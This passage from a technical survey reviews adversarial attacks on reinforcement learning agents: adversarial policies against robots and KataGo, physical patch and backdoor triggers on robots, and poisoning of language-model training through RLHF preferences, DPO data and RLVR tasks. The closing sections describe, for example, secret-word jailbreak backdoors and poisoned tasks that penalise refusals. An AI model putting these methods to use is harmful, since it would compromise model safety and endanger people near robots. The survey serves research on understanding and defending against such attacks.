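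The attack was less reliable when the adversary had less freedom. In humanoid sumo, a robot that lies down loses at once, so the adversary knelt in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games, but against two others the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, fewer than the best normal opponents did. The attack did worse still against four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues suggest this is because the adversary's joints supply only 15 of the victim's inputs there, compared with 24 for humanoids. But four-legged robots are also harder to topple, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of inputs.

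Training the runner further against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate in You Shall Not Pass from 87% to about 10%. The retrained runner lost its ability to beat a normal blocker, but training against both kinds of opponent prevented most of this loss. Gleave and colleagues then repeated the attack on the retrained runners and found new adversaries that won at least as often as the first. These lay on the ground and tripped the runner, so the retraining may have removed the original confusion but left a more ordinary physical weakness.

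### What reading the victim's internal state is worth

Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, measured how much faster an adversary learns if it can see inside the victim. They used a football simulator in which each agent controls a team of 11 players. The attacker cannot compute a gradient from the victim's reward back to the adversary's moves, because the game itself lies in between. Casper and colleagues instead gave the adversary extra inputs at every step:

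- the victim's action probabilities, which show what it is about to do;
- the victim's value estimate, which is roughly the adversary's own value with the sign reversed;
- the activations in the last layer of the victim's network, which summarise how it represents the game.

The adversaries trained against 20 victims for 50 million steps each. Those with access to the victim's activations did as well after 5 million steps as the black-box adversaries did after 50 million, and they performed better by the end of training. Access to only the victim's action probabilities and value estimates gave a smaller improvement.

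Unlike the transfer experiments on Atari games, this test shows how much less play an attacker needs when it knows more, because only the adversary's view changed while the victims and training method stayed the same. Adversaries with access to the activations needed about 45 million fewer steps of play. Casper and colleagues had trained the victims themselves, so the reduction may differ for other agents. They also argue that white-box attacks favour defenders, because a developer can always inspect its own agent's internals and most attackers cannot.

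### Attacking a superhuman Go program

The simulated robots were not expert players, so they might have failed because they lacked skill. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) tested this possibility on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19, and try to control more of the board. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. These points are the group's liberties.

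KataGo's neural network takes a board position and estimates a probability for each next move and the chance of winning. The program then searches possible continuations, adding one position to its search tree per "visit". On its own turns within the tree, it follows the move c with the highest score:

V(c) + α × P(c) × √(N − 1) / (1 + n(c)).

V(c) is the average estimated chance of winning after c, P(c) is the network's probability for c, n(c) is the number of positions examined after c, N is the number examined from the current position onward, including that position, and α is a constant. Suppose α is 1 and N is 101. A move with V = 0.6, P = 0.7 and n = 91 scores 0.6 + 0.7 × 10/92 = 0.68. A move with V = 0.5, P = 0.3 and n = 9 scores 0.5 + 0.3 × 10/10 = 0.80. The search examines the second move next, although its V and P are lower, because it has examined fewer positions after that move.

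Without search, KataGo plays at about the level of a weak professional. Wang and colleagues estimate that it is superhuman above 128 visits per move.

They limited themselves to gray-box access to KataGo's network, although its weights are public. The attack combines three methods.

KataGo learned by playing itself. In victim-play, the adversary instead plays a frozen copy of KataGo and learns only from its own turns, so that it learns to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

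**Adversarial tree search.** An ordinary search models the opponent as evaluating positions the same way the searcher does, so it predicts that the opponent will see a trap. The adversary's search instead samples KataGo's moves from KataGo's own network, so it can find traps that work against KataGo in particular. This model of KataGo is imperfect because it leaves out KataGo's search. A more accurate version runs that search too, but this multiplies the computation by KataGo's number of visits. An adversary using 600 visits against a victim using 4,096 would need about 2.5 million visits per move.

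The adversary trains on a curriculum because it starts with random weights and would lose almost every game against the full program, and so learn little. It begins against an early, weak version of KataGo and moves to a stronger one each time it wins often enough. After it reaches the newest network, the victim's search budget increases in stages, up to 131,072 visits in the longest training run.

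### A trick with passing

A game of Go ends when both players pass one after the other. The first adversary took one corner of the board and left scattered stones in the areas that KataGo dominated. When KataGo passed, the adversary passed too and won on points. Under the computer rules used for these games, an empty area counts for a player only if it borders none of the opponent's stones, so KataGo lost most of its territory because of the scattered stones.

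This adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% as much compute as KataGo. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's network predicted on average that it would win by about 134 points when it was one move away from losing by 86 points.

Human players would normally agree that the scattered stones were dead and remove them before counting, so KataGo would have won under human scoring. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo had trained on the computer rules, and that they had set it to use those rules and switched off its optional features for playing like a human. However, the attack stopped working once KataGo used 32 visits per move, and it lost all 1,000 games after Wang and colleagues added a rule that prevented KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result.

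### How the cyclic attack wins

Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the patched program. This adversary found a different weakness, which did not depend on passing or on how the players count points.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

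The first two rows are for the patched program and the last two for the original. The original lost slightly more often than the patched version at 4,096 visits, so the patch did not cause the weakness. The 72% comes from only 50 games, so it is uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

The attack works as follows.

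1. The adversary places a small group of stones that looks dead and lets KataGo surround it. KataGo's surrounding stones join up into a ring.
2. KataGo takes most of the rest of the board and builds a large lead.
3. The adversary gradually surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo often plays elsewhere, although it could save the ring with a simple move, such as capturing the small group inside.
4. The adversary fills the ring's last liberties and captures all of it at once, which turns a heavy defeat into a win.

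In one game that a Go expert on the team analysed, the adversary began the inner group at move 20 and started to encircle the ring at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could still have saved the ring with moves that a player with a few months' experience might have found. In most games, KataGo's network estimated KataGo's chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

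David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested that such programs have trouble judging groups that loop around and connect to themselves, which rarely occur in normal games. Wang and colleagues tested this by changing the colour of a single stone to break a ring without changing who was winning or which move was best. KataGo's evaluation changed greatly. The largest differences inside the network were in a few channels of layer 26, and later training on ring positions changed the same channels. These results support Wu's explanation but do not show where in the network the error starts.

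More search helps KataGo, but the adversary learned to set up captures that take more moves to complete. When KataGo used 1,600 visits, its last chance to prevent the capture came on average 6.4 moves beforehand. With ten million visits, it came 8.4 moves beforehand, so the search had to look further ahead to detect the threat. Wang and colleagues also gave KataGo a billion visits in five lost positions from games played at one million, and it still chose a losing move.

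The cyclic adversary took much more computing to train than the first. It used 2,223 days on a V100 graphics processor, or 14% of Wang and colleagues' estimate for KataGo's own training. An earlier version that used 7.6% already won 94% of games at 4,096 visits.

### Why amateurs beat the adversary

The adversary plays Go badly. A novice on the team beat it, and a public Go server ranked it at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level, after more than 2,300 games. It gives away most of the board to set its trap, so it loses heavily if the opponent notices the danger and saves the ring.

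The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary. Wang and colleagues use this as evidence that the adversary exploits a specific weakness in KataGo. If it had also beaten amateurs and other programs, it might simply have been better at Go. In the games against amateurs, the adversary's search modeled its opponent as KataGo, but Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of humans would have changed the result much.

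Some weak programs were also hard for the adversary to beat. Partway through training, the adversary began to lose more often to an early KataGo network that it had previously beaten. The expert's analysis suggests that this network played many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and that some of these moves happened to save its stones.

### From KataGo to other programs, and to human hands

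Wang and colleagues ran the cyclic adversary, without retraining, against two other superhuman programs. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. Its search still modeled the opponent as KataGo, so it repeatedly mispredicted the other programs' moves. The win rates are low but notable, because the best human players almost never beat such programs and this adversary loses to beginners.

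The team's Go expert did much better after studying the adversary's games and learning to carry out the attack without a computer's help. The expert won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program on a public server, and also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, which should make a strong player almost unbeatable. The expert also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits. Other players have since used the same strategy against several programs, including FineArt, whose code is not public.

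The expert did not need the victim's weights, any queries to its network, or many practice games against it. Someone who understands the strategy can adapt it when a program plays an unexpected move, whereas the trained adversary relied on a detailed prediction of one opponent. But finding the strategy took far more access, since the adversary trained on about a million games and could query KataGo's network throughout. An attacker could therefore look for a weakness in an open program and then use it against a closed one that shares the weakness.

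KataGo also provides a kind of evidence that is unavailable from agents trained by their attackers. Its developers had no part in planning the attack and had trained the program to be as strong as possible. Go players had used it since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, no one had exploited these flaws before. People outside the team later repeated the attack.

The test still favored the attacker in one respect, because Wang and colleagues had a frozen copy of KataGo and could play as many games against it as they liked. An attacker would find it harder to discover a new weakness in a closed program whose owner updates it or limits the number of games.

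### Three attempts to repair the weakness

Beginning in December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions in which an adversary was setting up the cyclic attack. After about five months, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a version using 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then retrained the adversary, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits and 17.5% at 100,000.

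Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether this kind of repair could work with more effort, along with two other defences, in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* They trained new adversaries with gray-box access against each defence.

The first defence was KataGo's own training on hand-made positions, which continued until May 2024. Retraining an adversary against it raised the adversary's win rate from 0% to 92% and took 8% as much computing as the defence. Tseng and colleagues' introduction does not state the search level for the 92% figure, and the adversary won less often at the higher levels in the table below. Another adversary used a new "gift attack", in which KataGo gives away two stones to set up a capture of one stone that the rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids. One of the adversary's dead groups then comes back to life.

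For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. About 18% of KataGo's games in each round were against the latest adversary. The final program beat all the adversaries from earlier rounds, but the ninth-round adversary, trained against it, won 90% of games using 26% as much computing. An adversary that had not taken part in the earlier rounds won 81% of games using 5% as much.

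The third defence used a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's. A convolutional network combines information from neighbouring points, and might struggle with a ring larger than the area it processes at once, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research organisation FAR.AI. A vision transformer can relate distant points on the board directly. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with this design and estimated that it reached the level of the best humans at 32,768 visits, but it was still vulnerable.

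| Victim | Adversary | Adversary's computing, as a share of the victim's | Win rate (victim's visits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, undefended | Original cyclic | 10% | 97% (4,096) |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift attack | 6% | 91% (512) |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 13% | 65% (4,096); 27% (65,536) |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained cyclic | 9% | 75% (4,096); 56% (65,536) |
| After nine rounds | Ninth-round adversary | 26% | 59% (4,096); 42% (65,536) |
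| After nine rounds | Separate adversary | 5% | 81% (512); 4% (4,096) |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic | 467% | 78% (65,536) |

Each adversary's share includes the compute used to train the earlier adversary it started from. The 10% in the first row is lower than Wang and colleagues' 14% because Tseng and colleagues use a higher estimate of KataGo's training compute.

The defences did make attacks harder. At 4,096 visits, the undefended program lost 97% of games, and every defended version of KataGo lost fewer. Search also became a more useful defence. Against the program from the nine-round defence, the separate adversary's win rate fell from 81% to 4% when the victim's visits rose from 512 to 4,096, and further training did not help the adversary. The original adversary, by contrast, had quickly learned to beat undefended KataGo at higher levels of search once it could beat it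 at low levels.

Stating the attacks' computing as a share of the victim's can understate how much they used, because the victim's total includes KataGo's original training. The nine rounds of defence added about 6,600 GPU-days to that total, much of it for the practice adversaries. The ninth-round adversary took 7,337 GPU-days, slightly more than the defence had added, while the separate adversary took 1,401, or about a fifth as much. The vision transformer had trained for only 563 GPU-days, so its weakness is poor evidence that a fully trained program of this kind would take little computing to attack. The result does show that the flaw is not limited to convolutional networks. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program may never meet an opponent that makes it judge rings correctly.

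The nine-round defence also weakened the program in ordinary play. The undefended version beat the defended one in 66% of games when both used 4,096 visits.

In the nine rounds run by Tseng and colleagues, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing as training the victim to resist them. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring, with a different size, location or inner group. A human can defend against all of these variations in the same way, but the network had to learn again for each one. The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024, so the win rates may not apply to later versions.

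### Attacks by bystanders

In Go and the robot contests, the attacker is the victim's opponent. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) instead studied attackers that take no part in the victim's task, such as other cars on the same road. They tested these attackers in a driving simulator and in the war game StarCraft II, where the attacker controlled neutral units beside two fighting sides.

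Peng and colleagues' attacker doesn't know the victim's network, observations or rewards. During an episode, it sees only what its own agents see. Afterwards, it learns whether the victim succeeded and what state the victim's agents were in. A neutral agent has no score to win, so the attacker must define what counts as progress towards making the victim fail. Peng and colleagues used damage to the victim and delays to its task, with weights chosen by hand.

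Because the attacker can't measure this progress at every step, it trains a network M to estimate it from the neutral agents' observations o₁, o₂, and so on. The training minimises

(R − Σₜ M(oₜ))²,

where R is a score for the outcome, high if the victim failed and zero if it succeeded. If a failure is worth 10 and the estimates for the separate steps add up to 7, the error is 3² = 9. Over many episodes, the network learns which situations tend to precede a failure, and the neutral agents can learn from its estimates at every step.

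| Task | Victim's success without attack | With attack |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, one soldier against one | 100% | 4% |
| StarCraft, one large unit against 30 small ones | 100% | 10% |
| StarCraft, eight soldiers against eight | 95% | 8% |
| StarCraft, mixed teams of ten | 96% | 0% |
| Motorway, three victim cars | 100% | 12% |
| Intersection, one victim car | 72% | 28% |

In each driving task, the attacker controlled three cars and there were only two other vehicles besides the victims, so its share of the traffic was far higher than it could expect on a public road. A car that blocks a lane can also delay or damage a victim whose policy has no particular flaw. Blinding the victim to the neutral agents, as Gleave and colleagues blinded their runner, would help distinguish deception from obstruction. Training also took many episodes, about two million for two neutral agents in the game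 with eight soldiers a side.

Retraining the victim against fixed attackers improved its performance under attack but worsened it otherwise. On one StarCraft map, its success rate rose from 0% to 80% under attack but fell from 95% to 35% without one. Peng and colleagues also tested PATROL, a defence designed for two-player contests, in the game with one soldier on each side. The victim won 82% of games under attack, but only 38% after the attacker changed the number of neutral agents and retrained them.

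## Evidence from physical robots, and who could mount these attacks

In a simulator, a perturbation reaches the victim exactly as the attacker computed it. On a robot, it may have to pass through a camera first, and the policy may use sensors that the attacker cannot tamper with. Few studies have tried these attacks on physical robots, and most of those report demonstrations or a handful of trials.

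### Between the simulator and the robot

The 8-bit format of camera images rounds away the smallest perturbations used against Atari agents, and ordinary changes in lighting can swamp larger ones. If a room gets 10% brighter, a mid-grey pixel goes from 0.5 to 0.55, a change five times as large as a perturbation budget of 0.01. Many policies also work from shrunken images. If a robot reduces a 640-by-480 image to 84 by 84, each pixel of the network's input covers about 44 camera pixels, so fine printed detail disappears.

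The viewing angle matters too. A flat patch seen from 70 degrees off centre looks about a third of its full width, and a camera on a robot's wrist changes its angle and distance constantly. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Patch*, therefore put the adversarial pattern on a solid object. In their simulations, a PPO-trained gripper had to reach a soup can, and they used the policy's weights to design a mustard bottle that would lure it away. The attacker looks for the texture T that minimises

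average over viewpoints τ of L(T, τ),

where the loss L is low when the gripper's next movement points at the bottle and brings it closer. Luring the gripper towards the bottle also keeps the bottle in view, so the attack can continue. The search starts with distant views, where only coarse patterns are visible, and then refines the details for close ones. It took about five hours on one graphics processor, and Lee and colleagues report that the attack also works on policies whose weights the attacker lacks, and in the real world.

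Many robots combine a camera with other sensors, such as LiDAR, which measures distances with a laser. A printed patch changes the camera image but not the measured distances. The wheeled-robot test in Zhang and colleagues' work on STAR suggests that controlling only part of a robot's input may still be enough for an attack to succeed.

The robot's body can also reduce the effect of an attack. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) gives trajectory smoothing and mechanical redundancy as reasons why attacks do less damage on a real robot than in simulation. With these, a wrong output from the network may change the robot's movement only slightly.

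### Computing the perturbation in advance

An attacker who alters sensor data during operation has to finish before the robot acts. In *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Tekgul and Marchal (2021) measured this limit on Atari games running at 60 frames per second. They found that the attacker has about 16 milliseconds per frame after subtracting the agent's response time.

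The fast gradient sign method takes only 1 to 2 milliseconds, but it changes the whole input, including earlier frames the agent has already stored, so the attacker would have to rewrite the agent's memory. Xiao and colleagues' reusable perturbation avoids repeated computation, but calculating it at the start of a Pong game took 5 to 7 seconds, so the attacker would have to pause the game or wait while the agent made about 100 decisions.

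Tekgul and Marchal instead prepared a universal perturbation, a single pattern that works on almost any observation, before the game began.

1. The attacker copies the victim's network and records one episode.
2. The attacker keeps the states where the choice of action matters most, judged by how widely the softmax of the Q-values varies.
3. Wherever the current pattern fails to change the agent's action, the attacker adds the smallest change that does, within the budget ε.
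4. The attacker repeats this until the pattern changes the action in 95% of the recorded states, or a set number of rounds is over.

Preparing the attack in Pong took 11 to 138 seconds on average, depending on the agent and the version of the attack. Adding the pattern to a frame took 0.027 milliseconds. The simplest version adds the same pattern to every frame the agent receives, so the agent stores frames that are already altered. With ε at 0.01, this version lowered a DQN agent's average return from 21 to −19.8 in Pong and from 34 to 4 in Freeway. The fast gradient sign method lowered it to −21 in Pong and 0 in Freeway.

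The attacks needed an ε of at least 0.2 to be effective on two simulated walking robots. For these robots, Tekgul and Marchal used the victim's value function, which is a weak guide to harmful actions. Schott and colleagues describe a related targeted attack called CopyCAT, which prepares one pattern for each action, so the attacker can then induce an action by adding its pattern, with no further computation. Universal patterns tend to be less effective than perturbations made for each observation.

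Preparing an attack in advance removes the time constraint, but the attacker still needs the victim's weights, or a good substitute, and a way to write to the victim's input.

### A backdoor on a TurtleBot3

*When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* presents the most detailed hardware results on a backdoor. The victim is a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot that has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. Its policy receives a camera image and 36 LiDAR distances. The attacker can alter only the image, by placing a printed patch on the floor. Because the distances depend on where the robot is, the same patch appears in many different observations.

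The attack, called DGBA, works as follows.

1. The attacker trains a normal navigation policy with PPO in a simulator.
2. The attacker runs the policy for 2,048 steps and ranks the steps by the absolute size of the advantage.
3. The attacker adds a patch to the images from the top 5% of steps, about 102, and leaves the LiDAR distances unchanged.
4. A diffusion model generates the patches, so their appearance varies. The program also changes their brightness, contrast and size, and sometimes covers part of them.
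5. The attacker trains the policy to give a chosen command when it sees a patch, while ordinary PPO training continues on the clean data. The commands are to turn left, turn right, drive straight or stop.

For the physical test, the researchers printed one generated patch and put it on the robot's route. Every attack used the same 5% poisoning rate and the same variations in patch appearance.

| Attack | PPO: reaches goal without patch | PPO: obeys patch | TRPO: reaches goal without patch | TRPO: obeys patch |
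|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1% | – | 93.4% | – |
| TrojDRL | 85.6% | 34.5% | 82.5% | 43.9% |
| BadRL | 87.3% | 57.0% | 88.2% | 46.5% |
| SleeperNets | 88.7% | 21.3% | 87.9% | 11.9% |
| DGBA | 89.1% | 83.5% | 90.7% | 76.3% |

Each part of the method contributed to the attack's success. On the PPO agent, the attack's success rate fell to 43.4% with a single fixed patch in training, 51.6% when the attacker poisoned random steps, and 56.7% without the changes in brightness, size and so on. Poisoning 15% of steps raised the rate to 89.4%, but the robot then reached its goal in only 81.6% of clean runs.

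The paper doesn't report the number of trials, so the differences are hard to judge. Chance could just barely explain the gap between DGBA and BadRL on the PPO agent if there were 20 trials per attack, but would be very unlikely to explain it if there were 100.

SleeperNets reached 100% in simulated tasks, so its 21.3% is a large drop. The paper attributes the drop to fixed triggers combined with changing LiDAR readings, but it includes no test without LiDAR, and variation in the camera image could have a similar effect. SleeperNets and TrojDRL also normally work by altering rewards, which this paper's attacker is not allowed to do. The paper does not explain how it adapted them.

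The attack also requires more access than the paper describes. The paper's attacker can insert triggers into a small share of the training data, but step 5 directly adjusts the policy towards the target command, which a data supplier could not do. A company that trains a policy and delivers it to a customer could carry out the attack.

### Other tests on hardware

Rathbun and colleagues transferred their Daze backdoor from a doctored simulator to two robots with depth cameras. A TurtleBot2 had to wait for another robot before crossing an intersection, and a Fetch robot had to carry a ball on a plate to a table. The trigger was a plus-shaped piece of foam hanging from the ceiling. When it was present, the TurtleBot2 drove into the other robot, and the Fetch spun to the left, hit a wall and dropped the ball.

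In simulation, the backdoor succeeded 92% of the time at the intersection and 93% in the ball task. The hardware evidence is videos and velocity recordings from two runs per task, so it shows that the backdoor can survive transfer to physical robots but not how often. Rathbun and colleagues also made the rooms closely resemble the simulations, using flat walls to hide background objects.

*When Robots Obey the Patch* reports that a printed patch made the robot fail in all nine runs, three on each of three tasks. Even if the true failure rate were only 72%, nine failures in a row would happen about one time in 20. The attacker did not have the weights of the victim, a vision-language-action model, which turns images and written instructions into movements. Such models are not necessarily trained with reinforcement learning.

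In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attacked a walking controller that had been used in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an underground robotics competition. They trained an adversary in simulation to make the four-legged ANYmal robot fall over. The adversary could change the robot's estimate of its orientation by up to 3 degrees and its steering commands by up to 0.5 metres per second or 0.5 radians per second. The researchers also limited how fast these changes could vary, so that the errors would look like those of a real sensor.

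The attack destabilised the real robot on flat ground, and an early stop protected it from a damaging fall. When Shi and colleagues scaled the orientation errors down to 2 degrees, the robot stayed upright in simulation and in reality.

### Which attackers fit these experiments

| Attacker's position | What it offers | Attacks that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Intercepting sensor data | Reading and altering observations | Imitation, if actions are visible too; Misalign for teams |
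| Spoofing GPS or LiDAR | Altering some readings without seeing the originals | Hadamard for teams; prepared patterns |
| Supplying a simulator | Control of observations and dynamics during training | Daze |
| Supplying a dataset | Control of stored records | Poisoning of offline agents |
| Downloading open weights | Full knowledge, but no contact with the robot | Gradient attacks, universal patterns, printed objects |
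| Standing near the robot | Control of what its camera sees | A patch or trigger prepared earlier |

Andam and colleagues draw the comparisons with interception and spoofing, but they don't explain how the attacker gains that access. Intercepting a signal can be much easier than altering it. Aircraft broadcast their position and velocity over an unencrypted system called ADS-B, and *Meta Policy Switching for Secure UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Airspace* (2025) suggests that an eavesdropper could use these broadcasts to train an imitation of a drone's policy. The eavesdropper could then compute perturbations, but would need another way to deliver them.

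Fan and colleagues note that the safe demonstrations their attack learns from need not come from the victim. An attacker who never observes the victim could therefore use demonstrations published to help others train safe robots.

Open weights can also expose related systems to attack. In *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026), attackers computed patches on one robot policy and applied them to others without further adjustment. The patches reduced the success rate of one of these policies from 99% to 37–42%, depending on the version. These policies, too, were not necessarily trained with reinforcement learning.

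Developers routinely add noise and random changes to simulators so that policies will cope with the real world. Rathbun and colleagues point out that a simulator's supplier could disguise the attack's trigger and random actions as part of this practice. They recommend simulators whose code the user can inspect, although inspection may miss the attack.

### The dispute over realism

Critics argue that someone who can rewrite a robot's sensor data has simpler ways to cause harm. Tekgul and Marchal accept a version of this argument, noting that an attacker who can rewrite the agent's memory does not need to compute a perturbation. *ASGARD* (Salehi and Pattabiraman, 2026) studies a comparable shortcut on drones. The attacker needs no knowledge of the neural network and exploits a software flaw to overwrite commands after the policy has computed them, for example by adding a constant to the roll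 command. An ordinary reinforcement learning controller completed 40% of missions and crashed in 47% when one of four commands was corrupted, and it completed none when all four were.

That small perturbations are harder to notice is a weak reply to Salehi and Pattabiraman's example, because checks on the policy's inputs also miss an overwritten command, and a small bias in the command can make the drone drift gradually. An observation attack does have one advantage, which is that the motors carry out exactly what the policy ordered, so comparing the policy's orders with the motors' actions reveals nothing.

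Physical triggers need no access to the robot's software once the robot is in use. Someone close enough to show the robot a printed patch could also push it or cover its camera, but a backdoor can let the attacker choose what the robot does and where, with little sign of interference. The attacker needs access that is harder to get earlier, either to corrupt the training or to obtain a model to design the patch on.

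The research may also be useful even if nobody attacks a robot this way. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) argues that digital attacks on driving policies are a flexible way to search for weaknesses. The best evidence for this comes from Shi and colleagues, who tested a simpler walking controller in simulation. None of four standard push tests made the robot fall in 1,000 trials, while a learned attack with the same force limit always did. They also gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple the simulated robot with a joystick, and only three succeeded.

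Worst-case attacks can also help set a limit on ordinary sensor error. ANYmal's orientation estimate was at times wrong by almost 3 degrees during a normal indoor walk, as large as the errors in the successful attack. Shi and colleagues conclude that the risk of such a failure in normal operation is not negligible. But in their simulations, false orientation readings alone could not make the robot fall. The attacker also had to control the steering commands or push the robot, and to time the errors well. Ordinary errors of 3 degrees are therefore much less dangerous than the attack. Two degrees is also not a proven safe limit, because it comes from scaling down one learned attack, and a different attack might succeed at that level.

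These robot studies all used robots under the researchers' own control, and none reports an attack on a reinforcement learning system in everyday use. The closest case is in Go, where people have used the cyclic attack to beat programs on a public server.

A lack of reported attacks on robots would be weak evidence of safety. A robot that hits a wall because of an adversarial patch looks much like one with a software fault, and an operator who discovers an attack may not disclose it. If learned controllers became common and careful investigations of their failures still found no attacks, that would suggest that attackers prefer other methods, but it would not show that the controllers could withstand an attack.

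## Poisoning language models that are trained by reinforcement learning

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first pretrain it to predict the next token in a large body of text, mostly from the web. They then train it to imitate demonstrations of good responses, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Many developers then use reinforcement learning, with the language model as the policy. The text so far is the observation, each new token is an action, and the reward usually comes when the response is complete. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which they would prefer. In mathematics and programming, software can check the answer instead, which gives a "verifiable" reward. Some models also learn to use tools such as a command line,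 so their actions can include running commands on a real computer.

Each stage takes in material that an outsider might corrupt.

| Stage | What the attacker corrupts | Who might be able to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web text | Anyone whose pages end up in the dataset |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Demonstrations | A contributor to a public dataset |
| Preference training | Comparisons between responses | A paid annotator, or users who rate responses |
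| Reinforcement learning | The reward function, or the tasks it scores | A supplier of training tasks |
| Tool use during training | What a tool returns | The operator of a server that the model contacts |
| Release of the model | The weights | Whoever supplies the model |

*AI Integrity* (2026) describes a hypothetical attack in which ordinary users draw out bad responses and then give them a "thumbs up".

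### An annotator with a secret word

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) studies an attacker who works as an annotator. The attacker writes harmful requests that contain a secret word and marks the more harmful response as the better one. The attacker wants the model to comply with any harmful request that contains the word and to refuse other harmful requests as usual.

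The reward model gives each response a score, r. It is trained so that the probability of a person preferring response 1 to response 2 is

1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

Scores of 2 and 1, for example, mean a 73% chance that people prefer the first response. The attacker can't set these scores directly and can only swap which of two responses is marked as preferred. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* notes that this affects the policy less directly and less predictably than changing numerical rewards would.

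Rando and Tramèr tested models with 7 and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons, or 212 of them, was enough to corrupt the reward model. When the secret word was present, its accuracy at picking the safer response fell from about 75% to 44%, so it preferred the harmful response more often than not.

The language model trained on those rewards, however, stayed safe until about 5% of the comparisons (roughly 2,100) were poisoned. The attacker cannot choose what the language model writes during reinforcement learning, so a corrupted reward model can reward a harmful response only if the language model happens to produce one, and a well-behaved model rarely does. Poisoning 3% of the comparisons was enough when training went through the data twice or when the attacker targeted a single topic.

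Reinforcement learning also made the successful attacks more general. Models trained with PPO extended the behaviour to new topics, whereas models that only imitated the poisoned data did not. Rando and Tramèr assumed that nobody checked the annotators' labels and that the developer reused the attacker's prompts in the reinforcement learning stage. They call a 5% poisoning rate likely impractical.

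### How much poisoned data an attacker needs

Later work found that vulnerability to poisoning depends heavily on the training method. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the language model to favour the preferred response in each pair, so the attacker's labels act on the model directly. *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) reports that attacks on DPO succeeded with as little as 0.5% of the data poisoned, compared with at least 4% for methods based on PPO. For models that also process images, *DPOison-VL* (2026) reports high success rates with 2% of the preference data poisoned.

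An attacker who can poison two stages of training needs less poisoned data in each. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, poisoned both the demonstrations and the preference data. In a model with 1.7 billion parameters, poisoning 1.5% of the DPO data alone gave a 92.8% success rate, while poisoning 1% of it and 0.5% of the refusal demonstrations gave 100%. With PPO, neither attack worked alone, even with 5% of the comparisons poisoned, but the two together succeeded in every model except the smallest.

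There were 4,500 demonstrations of refusals, so 0.5% is only about 22 demonstrations, and the 2% used in the PPO experiments is 90. The attacker needed far more poisoned comparisons than poisoned demonstrations.

These PPO results are hard to reconcile with Rando and Tramèr's success at 5%. In their main experiments, they also included the poisoned examples in supervised fine-tuning, so they may have poisoned two stages without studying them separately. However, they state that the attack also works with clean demonstrations. The two studies used different models and settings, and neither settles the disagreement.

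It is also unclear whether the share of poisoned data or the number of poisoned examples matters more. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens and found that the number of poisoned documents needed stayed about the same. In Anthropic's account, 250 documents were enough at every size, although the backdoors were simple and triggered low-stakes behaviour. Rando and Tramèr had concluded that the share matters more, because two passes over data with 3% poisoning worked less well than one pass with 5%. But the second pass repeated the same poisoned examples instead of adding new ones, so their comparison is weak evidence against a fixed number.

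### Rewards from automatic checks

Training on verifiable rewards uses no preference labels, and Sanderson and colleagues argue that this makes it essentially immune to preference poisoning. The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several responses to each task, and training strengthens or weakens each one according to its advantage, which here is

(its reward − the group's average reward) / (the standard deviation of the group's rewards).

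An attacker can still supply training tasks. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) added 200 poisoned tasks to training sets of 8,000 to 13,000 without changing the checking software. Each poisoned task combined an ordinary problem with a harmful request so that the model received no reward if it refused. The attacker did not know the victim's architecture and selected the tasks by testing them on other models.

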